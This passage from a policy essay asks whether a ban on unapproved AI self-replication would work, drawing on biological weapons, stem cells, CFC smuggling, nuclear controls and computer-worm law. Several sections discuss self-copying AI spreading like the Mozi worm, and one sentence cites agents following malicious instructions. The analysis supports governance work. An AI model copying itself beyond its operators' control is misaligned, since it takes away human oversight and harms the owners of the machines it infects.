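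Zilinskas also attributes some of the programme's secrecy to the ban. Soviet officials classified the programme more highly than their nuclear weapons because they expected it to become illegal. But Carus notes that every country's biological weapons programme was highly secret even before the treaty.

The programme did harm, including a 1979 anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people, and it could have done far more in a war. But it fell short of its aims. Nearly two decades after the leadership approved an expansion based on genetic engineering, its stockpile in 1990 still consisted of bacteria and viruses that had not been genetically modified. Leitenberg adds that virtually none of its weapons or knowledge seems to have spread to other countries.

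The treaty's wider record is mixed. Carus counts about two dozen countries that have probably had a biological weapons programme in the past century, most of them small, short-lived and unsophisticated. As many as eight programmes may have been active in 1990, fifteen years after the treaty took effect. In a 2025 report, the US State Department judged that North Korea still had a national offensive programme (Radio Free Asia, *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025) and raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China (The Washington Times, 2025). More than 180 countries have joined the treaty, but nobody knows how many of them would have developed these weapons without it.

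### Scientists under restriction

Critics also expect a ban to drive research to countries with fewer rules. American limits on stem-cell funding are a useful test, although they were much weaker than a ban. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

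Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the restriction's effect. They took 16 important early papers on these cells and counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited them. To estimate what would have happened without the restriction, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. American scientists had pioneered both fields in 1998, but the government had not restricted research on RNA interference.

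American output was 35–40% lower than expected after the policy began. The gap was widest in 2002–2003, at about 59%, then narrowed, averaging 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Some of the early drop may have come from scientists' fear that the new administration would ban the research altogether.

Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost fully, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Harvard, for example, opened a stem-cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept the privately funded work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001, but no effect appeared after that.

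The restriction therefore favored suppliers with wealth and foreign contacts more than it favored unscrupulous ones. Furman and colleagues measured American output relative to that of other countries, so their estimates cannot show how much research moved abroad and how much never happened. Israel, Singapore and South Korea, which supported the work more actively, were not rogue states.

The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and many people thought he had overtaken the Americans. Hwang was unscrupulous. He admitted using eggs from junior members of his own team, and investigators found that he had faked the results that seemed to put him in the lead.

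He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went much further than his colleagues thought acceptable when he used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, to edit embryos that became twin girls. In November 2018 he announced their birth. He had tried to protect them from HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, but his edits did not match the natural mutation known to give that protection, and doctors already had safer ways to prevent infection.

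Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos, as He Jiankui did, but set no clear criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him 3 million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues and confirmed that a third edited child had been born. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

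In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he planned to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead after health officials called the idea premature. By late 2025 no other team had announced a birth from an edited embryo, though a few American start-ups had begun raising money to work towards one. Other scientists' restraint did not make He Jiankui the leader of a growing field. His experiment sent him to prison and led China to tighten its law.

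He Jiankui's case also warns of what a single violator can do. He made changes to three people's DNA that they could pass on to their children before the authorities stopped him. The harm stayed limited partly because each new case would have needed a clinic, skilled embryologists and willing parents. Someone who released a self-copying AI system would need far less help to release another, and might not need to, because the first could keep copying itself.

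### Careful and careless AI developers

The AI version of the argument is that if the developers who take safety most seriously hold back, careless competitors or rival states will take the lead. Scott Alexander and the ITIF's Daniel Castro have made versions of this argument. There is some evidence that developers differ in how safe their products are. Remler (2026) says in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that agents built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models.

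These differences would matter much more under a ban on powerful models, or on all models that can copy themselves, than under a ban on unapproved copying alone. Under either broader ban, careful developers might withdraw useful products, and some of their customers would probably turn to suppliers with weaker safeguards.

Lawful operators also probably don't hold criminals back by competing with them for vulnerable machines. A company that runs copies on servers it owns or rents takes no such machines from criminals, so criminals would gain none if it stopped. Lawful operators more plausibly restrain criminals by fixing security flaws, and a ban could exempt that work.

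Supporters of bans reply that advanced technology takes money and talent, which outlaws lack. Terrorists' experience with biological weapons supports this argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, was rich and had recruited trained scientists, but its attempts to cause mass casualties with biological agents failed. In 2018, Carus knew of no public evidence that any terrorist group was able to cause mass casualties with such agents.

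The reply is more convincing for training models than for copying them. A criminal group probably could not afford to train a new frontier model, but it could download an existing one and improve the software around it. How dangerous the group became would then depend largely on the best model it could obtain, and therefore on which models lawful developers published and how well they protected the rest.

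The reply hardly works for a government, which can hire the people it needs. An intelligence service might want self-copying software for spying or sabotage, and a law that applied only to companies would not stop it. The Soviet case suggests that governments might also build such software because they suspected others of doing so. A treaty without inspections would do little to reduce that suspicion.

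### When the least cautious developer decides

Letting each developer decide creates a similar problem. If any one of them can release a system that nobody can recall, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this can happen even if every developer means well.

One of their examples involves something that copies itself, the rabbit. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but one person was enough. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, thinking they would do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

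In the model, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each person estimates *V* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance that one person wrongly goes ahead is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

With *N* people judging independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

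*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table applies their formulas to a moderately harmful action (*V* = −1) and a more harmful one (*V* = −2). The last two rows use the numbers of operators from the earlier example, first after the ban and then before it.

| People able to act | Chance that someone does, *V* = −1 | Chance that someone does, *V* = −2 |
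|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 16 | 94% | 31% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 90% |

Reducing the number of operators from 100 to 16 hardly changes the outcome for the moderately harmful action, because at least one of the 16 is still likely to misjudge it. For the more harmful action, the chance of at least one misjudgment falls from 90% to 31%.

Adverse selection would reduce that benefit. The operators who obey a ban are probably also the most cautious, and many of them would never have taken the risk. If that were true of all 84 who stopped, their stopping would prevent nothing, and the ban would help only by making the remaining 16 more reluctant to act.

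The model probably also overstates the danger because it treats everyone's errors as independent. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The more their errors overlap, the less each additional developer adds to the risk. But the model leaves out commercial pressure and malice, which would increase the risk.

Well-meaning people could reduce the problem without a law by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if harmful and beneficial actions are equally common, each of two people should act only when they estimate the action's value at above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. People could also share information, take a vote or defer to existing laws. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research combining DNA from different organisms,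 and the pause held until they settled on safety guidelines the next year. None of this would restrain an operator who doesn't care about the harm, so deterring that person requires a credible threat of punishment.

Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents who ignored the majority, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up this point. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could still be real if people in the past deferred too much, which would have counteracted it. The objection is also weaker against a narrow ban on unapproved copying, because dissidents would still be free to publish, criticise and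 leak.

A national law does not solve the problem between countries, since the government with the most favourable view of an activity is the most likely to allow it. A treaty can, but if every country must ratify it before it takes effect, the most sceptical government can block it for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Negotiators can avoid it by letting the treaty start with fewer members, but this leaves the least cautious governments outside.

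## Bans on nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals

Supporters of AI bans also cite precedents. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that underground AI research would slow immensely if the authorities pursued it as they would someone enriching uranium in a garage. David Manheim cited the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals in the 2023 debate about pausing AI. Smugglers and cheats evaded both the nuclear and the ozone rules, sometimes for years, but neither black market grew large enough to cancel out the ban's effects.

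### The phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in insulating foam. They are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart. The chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol at first required only a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the science became clearer and substitutes improved. Developed countries had to stop making CFCs for most uses by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

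Only a few companies made CFCs on a large scale. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's supply, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. Rich countries contribute to a fund that pays poorer ones to convert their factories. The UN's Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that members agreed in November 2026 to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years. It also reports that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

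The ozone layer is recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its peak ozone loss was more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The hole's severity in any one year depends partly on the weather, but modelling in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* suggests the hole will largely stop appearing by 2065 if countries comply.

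### Freon through Miami

CFCs remained legal and cheap in developing countries after rich countries banned their production, which created an opportunity for smugglers. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that could not use the new refrigerants without modification. The United States also taxed CFCs heavily, so smuggling was profitable even before the production ban began.

The Minnesota Daily reported that a pound of CFCs cost less than $2 in India or Mexico and sold for $13–20 on the American black market. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, a Florida prosecutor ranked CFCs second only to cocaine by value among contraband passing through the port of Miami.

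Russia missed its 1996 deadline. The Indian magazine Down To Earth identified at least seven Russian factories as the main source of an illegal trade of 30,000 tonnes a year. These factories could make 52,700 tonnes a year, about half of it for export. If the smuggling figure is right, some of the illegal supply must have come from elsewhere or from chemicals meant for Russian customers.

American enforcement caught only a small part of the trade. By the time of the Minnesota Daily's report, officials had confiscated 1.5 million pounds in total, but they estimated that smugglers had brought in 20 million pounds in the previous year alone. In Miami, an operation called Cool Breeze led to 17 convictions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Newest item on black market* (1999). A customs agent told the paper that smugglers had learned to "try it someplace else". The Los Angeles Times'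 *U.S. Authorities Try to Put Freon Black Market on Ice* (1997) describes a dramatic shift in smuggling from Miami to the southern border.

The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals pushed a large amount of trade into the black market, but it did not backfire. *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, from the European industry body EFCTC, puts illegal trade in the mid-1990s at up to 38,000 tons a year, or 20% of legal trade. That implies about 190,000 tons of legal trade and a total of 228,000 tons. The world had used about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s, so even with the highest estimate of smuggling, the total had fallen by more than three-quarters. A smuggled kilogram also did the same damage to the ozone layer as a legal one, so harm per unit could not rise as it did with methanol in bootleg liquor.

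Smuggling eventually fell, probably more because it lost supply and customers than because of the arrests. Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000 with money from foreign donors, and drivers scrapped their old cars. Illegal trade continued in poorer countries, and EFCTC cites a UN estimate of up to 14,000 tonnes a year there in 2006.

### A secret violation, found in the air

Countries were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly in foam, by 2010, and they reported production close to zero. Old foam would go on leaking for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead.

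The concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year from 2015 to 2017. New emissions in the northern hemisphere seemed to be part of the cause, although slower destruction of CFC-11 in the stratosphere could also have slowed the decline. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%, and the researchers' models could not reproduce this without new emissions in the north. At an observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 also began to arrive with extra amounts of other industrial chemicals, and wind patterns pointed to eastern Asia as the source.

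Montzka and colleagues estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, though changes in air circulation might account for up to half of that. They also considered whether old foam was leaking faster, perhaps because insulated buildings were being demolished. But the leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions were falling in the United States, where demolition should have had an early effect. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 in secret.

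In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Hebei and Shandong. EIA's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China* reports that the group's investigators had already visited the area in 2018 and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam makers.

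China announced tougher enforcement and inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production, so much of the effect may have come from producers who stopped before anyone caught them.

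The violation went undiscovered for about five years, but most of it was then reversed in little more than a year. If emissions had stayed as high as in 2014–2016, the Antarctic ozone layer would have taken well over a decade longer to recover. Some of the damage is still to come, because much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably inside foam that will leak for decades. Estimates of this stock range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

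Discovery also depended on where the monitoring stations were. Nobody has identified the source of the rest of the increase, partly because large regions have no station nearby. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track ozone recovery is disappearing. At their November meeting, the treaty's members discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them or on new measures against illegal trade.

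A legal exemption may now be a bigger problem than smuggling. The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects losses of 3.6%. Without new controls, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

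### Controlling the material for a bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, treats countries unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire any, and received a right to civilian nuclear technology in return. A 2017 treaty bans the weapons for all its members, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

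The basic principles of a bomb have been public for decades, so governments concentrate on controlling the material. A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons typically need about 90%. The different forms of uranium are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant must separate them by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium comes from reactors, and a specialised plant has to extract it from dangerously radioactive used fuel.

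Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of this material goes missing. Each country declares what it has and where. The inspectors measure it, install seals and cameras, and return to check whether the amounts still match. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly what a country would need for its first bomb.

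Checking what a country declares works poorly if it has material or plants that it never declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked countries to accept broader inspections that let it visit more places and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles that show how far uranium has been enriched.

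Enrichment has also become easier to hide. Early plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. Commercial companies developed centrifuges largely because they use less power. So a technology that is easier to hide spread for reasons that had little to do with the ban, as stronger cannabis did.

### The Khan network

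In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and details of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he led the enrichment programme that produced material for its bombs.

From the late 1980s Khan and a group of foreign middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They bought parts from companies in several countries, had others made at a factory in Malaysia, and shipped goods through Dubai. Libya also received a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and he spent about five years under house arrest.

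Khan's network operated for some 15 years despite export controls and intelligence agencies, so the regime failed to contain the technology. But his customers still had to get thousands of delicate centrifuges working together. Libya never managed it. Iran made its first purchases around 1987 and announced only in 2006 that it had enriched uranium. North Korea's first bombs used plutonium from its own reactor, not uranium from Khan's centrifuges. Having the designs was only the start of the work, whereas someone who obtains an AI model's weights already has the finished product.

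For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with uranium in a garage is weaker than it sounds. Fear of the police may deter some people, but hardly anyone could enrich a useful amount of uranium at home even if it were legal.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said ten countries might have them by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded. By 1975 China and India had tested nuclear devices and Israel had probably built some, which brought the total to seven. Pakistan and North Korea have since brought it to nine. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

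This is a much better outcome than Kennedy feared, but the treaty may not have caused it. Forecasts at the time relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, and many of those countries may never have wanted one. Kennedy was also arguing for a treaty to restrict nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger.

American alliances probably mattered a great deal. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. It might have done so without a treaty, but the treaty strengthened its case.

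Comparing members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members would also be misleading. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all have nuclear weapons, while nearly all the countries that joined without nuclear weapons still have none. But a government that wants a bomb has good reason not to sign, so the difference partly reflects what governments had already decided. North Korea, however, signed, then cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

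The Non-Proliferation Treaty may still have helped undecided governments. Its inspections let a country give up nuclear weapons with some confidence that its neighbours had done the same, an assurance the Biological Weapons Convention did not offer. This effect is plausible but can't be measured, because there is no Cold War without the treaty to compare against.

### What the two bans had in common

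The nuclear and ozone rules shared most of five advantages:

- Few producers could make the banned thing on a large scale.
- Production depended on an input that was scarce or easy to control.
- Violations left a trace that outsiders could detect.
- People who gave it up had an acceptable substitute.
- Few people or governments wanted the banned thing itself.

The table applies the same list to the other bans. The scores are judgements, and some are debatable.

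| Banned or restricted | Few producers | Scarce input | Detectable trace | Acceptable substitute | Limited demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium | Partly: tests are easy to detect, small centrifuge plants are not | Partly: alliances and conventional weapons | Yes |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes | Partly: the main ingredients had other industrial uses | Yes: the gases themselves | Yes | Yes, once substitutes existed |
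| Alcohol, 1920–1933 | No | No | Partly: breweries, but not home production | No | No |
| Cocaine | Partly: a few countries, but many growers and gangs | Partly: coca leaf | Partly: coca fields, but not small shipments | No | Partly: a small share of adults |
| Strong encryption, 1990s | No | No | No | No: weaker keys gave much less protection | No |
| Music files | No | No | Partly: users' internet addresses | Yes, once good legal services existed | No |

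The pattern fits the two successes, as expected, because the list is based on them. Cases that weren't used to draw up the list are a fairer test. The American crackdown on ephedrine fits because it worked only until methamphetamine producers found alternatives. The Soviet biological weapons programme also fits, since it had few producers but left no trace that outsiders could easily measure.

Users have less reason to break a ban if they have an acceptable alternative. But the methamphetamine case also shows that a substitute can work against a ban, because producers who have an alternative ingredient can get around it.

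Some of the advantages came partly from policy. CFC makers had more reason to develop substitutes once they expected a ban, and the treaty's fund made those substitutes affordable in poorer countries. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists money, accessible alternatives and reliable monitoring among the requirements for further progress.

The list is better at predicting how complete and lasting a ban will be than whether it will backfire. Alcohol scores low on every item, yet Prohibition probably reduced drinking, at least for several years.

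### Banning plutonium instead of catastrophe

The two bans may also have succeeded because their rules cover things officials can measure before any harm occurs. The Montreal Protocol restricts listed chemicals rather than "damage to the ozone layer". Nuclear inspectors look for missing kilograms of plutonium, and an export-control agreement on missiles applies its strictest limits to missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

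Some proposals for AI would instead ban any system that could lead to human extinction. A court could not wait for extinction to prove that a system was covered, and companies would dispute the risk of every system before then. Advocates of more precise rules would ban measurable precursors, such as specific capabilities or training above a set amount of computing power. Autonomous replication could be one of these precursors, since researchers can already test for it.

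When a rule sets a measurable limit, people often stay just within it, as companies do when they avoid tax legally. Fines may not deter them from breaking the rule if doing so is more profitable. The nuclear rules have much stronger enforcement, including economic sanctions and sometimes military strikes.

A precise rule can also use the wrong measure. In 1994 the United States banned assault weapons partly by listing models and features such as bayonet mounts. Manufacturers removed enough features to sell similar rifles, and some hunting rifles that were at least as powerful stayed legal. The ozone treaty's exemption for raw materials was just as clear, but it relied on a leakage estimate that proved much too low.

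Such rules therefore need regular revision. The Montreal Protocol allows members to speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without ratifying a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind everyone, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting.

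## Laws against computer worms

Laws against computer worms are the closest precedent for a ban on AI replication because they apply to software that copies itself, unlike controls on plutonium and CFCs, which apply to materials. Worms usually get into new machines by exploiting security flaws or guessing passwords. Governments have prosecuted people for releasing them since the 1980s, and releasing one onto other people's machines is now a crime in most countries.

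### What the law punishes

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that disrupted computers across the United States. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the ruling on his appeal, he wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and meant the worm to go unnoticed. Before copying itself to a machine, the worm checked whether the machine already had a copy. In case someone faked a yes, Morris made the worm install another copy every seventh time it got that answer. This happened far more often than he expected. Copies piled up until machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and cleaning up cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

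A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He appealed, arguing that he had never intended any damage, but the judges held that the government only had to prove he had intended to access the computers without authorisation. He also argued that he had permission to use several computers on the network and had merely exceeded that permission. The judges rejected this too, because the worm had broken into machines where he had no account.

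The act's later wording, published by GovInfo, also covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program and so intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, as amended, divides the subject into several offences.

| Section | What it punishes | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gaining access to a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorised | 2 years |
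| 3 | Knowingly doing something unauthorised to a computer, with the intention of impairing it or recklessly | 10 years |
| 3ZA | The same kind of act where it causes or risks serious damage, for instance to the economy or the environment | 14 years, or life if it seriously threatens lives, health or national security |
| 3A | Making or supplying a program intended for one of these offences, or supplying one in the belief that somebody is likely to use it for them | 2 years |

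Neither country's law forbids self-copying code as such. People can write a worm, study it and run it on their own machines, provided they have no criminal purpose. Around 1980, researchers at Xerox in California used worms to share work among idle computers on the company's own network. One worm malfunctioned overnight and crashed machines throughout the building, but the researchers had not broken into any computers.

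The last offence in the table might already apply to some AI developers. A British prosecutor could argue that a developer committed it by publishing an open-weight model while believing that criminals were likely to use it to break into computers. A court would have to decide what counts as "likely" and whether the offence covers general-purpose models.

### How far activity fell, and how soon it came back

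Finding whoever wrote a worm can take years, so police and companies have often targeted botnets, the networks of infected machines that criminals control remotely.

One of the biggest early successes came from two internet providers, without police involvement. In November 2008, they cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose customers included the operators of six major botnets. Clayton (2009) writes in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* that complaints about the firm had achieved nothing until the providers saw the results of a Washington Post investigation. The botnets lost contact with their controllers, and Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, recorded a fall of about 60% in attempts to deliver spam. But *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) and *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) both report that spam started to rise again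 after two weeks and was back at its old level within four months.

Mori and colleagues found that a company in Tokyo was still receiving only about half its peak volume of spam more than four months later, while spam to a research network was almost back to normal by April. Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, sent 30–45% of the company's spam in mid-2008 but only 2–8% in early 2009, by which time spammers had moved to other botnets.

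Spammers also seem to have become more careful. Martin cites Google researchers who thought spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent fewer messages, or running botnets below capacity to avoid attention. At a British internet provider, Clayton found that the spam that was easiest to block had fallen the most. Emails to non-existent addresses, for instance, dropped from as many as 900,000 a day to about 50,000. The remaining spam was therefore harder to block on average, but there was much less of it for several months.

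Conficker, a worm that appeared the same month, infected millions of Windows computers that lacked a recent security update. Every day, each infected machine checked 250 newly generated web addresses for instructions. The worm's author needed to register only one, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. The author responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day.

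The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that the group kept the worm's author from controlling the botnet, although nearly a million machines received the new version. That conclusion relies on interviews with 15 of the group's members, who also reviewed the draft, but independent researchers largely agree with it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the attackers eventually abandoned Conficker.

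Cleaning the machines went much worse. Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million were still infected with Conficker six years later. Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010 and then fell by 37% a year in the median country. National clean-up centres in countries such as Germany and Japan had no visible effect. Internet providers may have decided that a worm without a controller did not justify the cost of contacting customers, but the infected machines were still open to other attacks. About 15% of the internet addresses in GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data, though a stricter day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

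Police did better at cleaning up Emotet, which criminals rented to install other malware, such as ransomware, on victims' computers. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) describes how authorities from eight countries took over its several hundred servers in January 2021. In April they used those servers to uninstall Emotet from the infected machines. Emotet returned in November, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), because the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, installed it on machines they already controlled.

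Emotet was smaller when it returned after the takedown. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counts about 130,000 infected machines in the first four months after its return, compared with more than 1.6 million before the takedown. The earlier total covers a longer period, so daily numbers are a fairer comparison. These averaged 40,000 in 2019 and were about 6,400 in early March 2022, just after a sharp dip. ITPro reported that in November 2022, after another break of about four months, the operators were again launching hundreds of thousands of attacks a day.

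### When the code is already out

Mirai, a worm that appeared in 2016, infected routers, cameras and similar devices whose owners had never changed the factory password. Its author published the source code at the end of September. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* puts the number of infections at 200,000–300,000 then and 600,000 two months later, as other criminals built their own versions. By the end of February 2017, the number had fallen to about 100,000.

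Enforcement may have made things worse in the case of Mirai. According to SecurityWeek, its creator's botnet had begun to shrink once the malware made the news. A common explanation for why he released the code is that he wanted to hide among imitators before investigators identified him. If so, fear of arrest led him to make the code available to many more people. But this is evidence about one person's motive, and the surge lasted months rather than years.

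In December 2017, the Justice Department announced that three young Americans had pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by operating Mirai. After they had helped the FBI with other cases, the court sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay $127,000. Infections had fallen months before the convictions, so the convictions cannot explain the fall, and they could not take the code out of circulation.

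The Mozi worm is a better guide to what AI copies might do with nobody in charge. It first appeared in 2019 and has no central servers. Each infected device stores the worm and passes it on, and the devices find one another through a distributed lookup system built on BitTorrent's. In late 2023 somebody, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out a program that replaced Mozi on infected devices and shut itself down. Many people thought this had ended Mozi.

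Nearly two years later, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found an average of 12,501 devices a day infected with Mozi, as they report in *MoZombie*. Earlier studies had found 10,000–20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022. The studies used different methods, so the three figures are only roughly comparable, but the worm had plainly survived. It was still exploiting the same flaws, apparently without anyone maintaining it.

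The AI replicator that Zhou and Freeman expect would have no central point either, and it would spread through the same sort of poorly secured household devices, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns*. Judging by Mozi, a population of such replicators could last for years after its makers lost interest, but could also stay fairly small. However, an AI system that could find new flaws would have more machines to infect than Mozi does.

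### Which of these outcomes depend on the ban

The market for malware did not need a ban to arise. A critic of replication bans could still cite nearly four decades of worm law as a failure, because criminals continue to rent out malware and learn from each takedown. But the lack of a ban did not make the ILOVEYOU worm less harmful or its author easier to stop. In May 2000 the worm spread by email to millions of computers, and investigators traced it to a student in Manila. Prosecutors had to drop the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done. The Philippine congress passed one within weeks.

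Much of the criminals' adaptation would have happened even if worms had been legal. Conficker's author was mainly responding to companies and researchers, who would have defended their computers anyway. Police can also arrest people and seize servers, which may speed up the adaptation but also interrupt the attacks.

Supporters of a ban can point out that no lawful company spreads worms and that hardly anybody thinks legal worms would be safer. But the law is only part of the reason. Companies have little legitimate business reason to enter people's computers without permission, and one that tried would face lawsuits even if no criminal law existed. Welchia was probably the closest thing to a benevolent worm. In 2003 it removed a harmful worm called Blaster from Windows computers and tried to install the missing security update, but it generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks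 itself.

There was hardly any legal trade in worms, so the ban could drive out few scrupulous suppliers and send few customers to criminals. These two steps of the backfire argument therefore barely apply to worms, and the same is largely true of a ban that covers only unapproved AI copying.

Victims of a worm can report the infection without admitting to a crime. A heroin buyer has broken the law along with the dealer, so neither will call the police. This difference exists because the owner of a hacked computer never consented, and it would exist without a ban. It helps less than one might hope because many owners never notice the infection, as Conficker's long decline shows.

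Open cooperation among defenders depends heavily on how legislators write the law. Microsoft and its partners could analyse the Conficker worm, publish their findings and run servers that received connections from infected machines. A law against possessing self-copying code could have made some of that work illegal, or at least made companies' lawyers wary of it.

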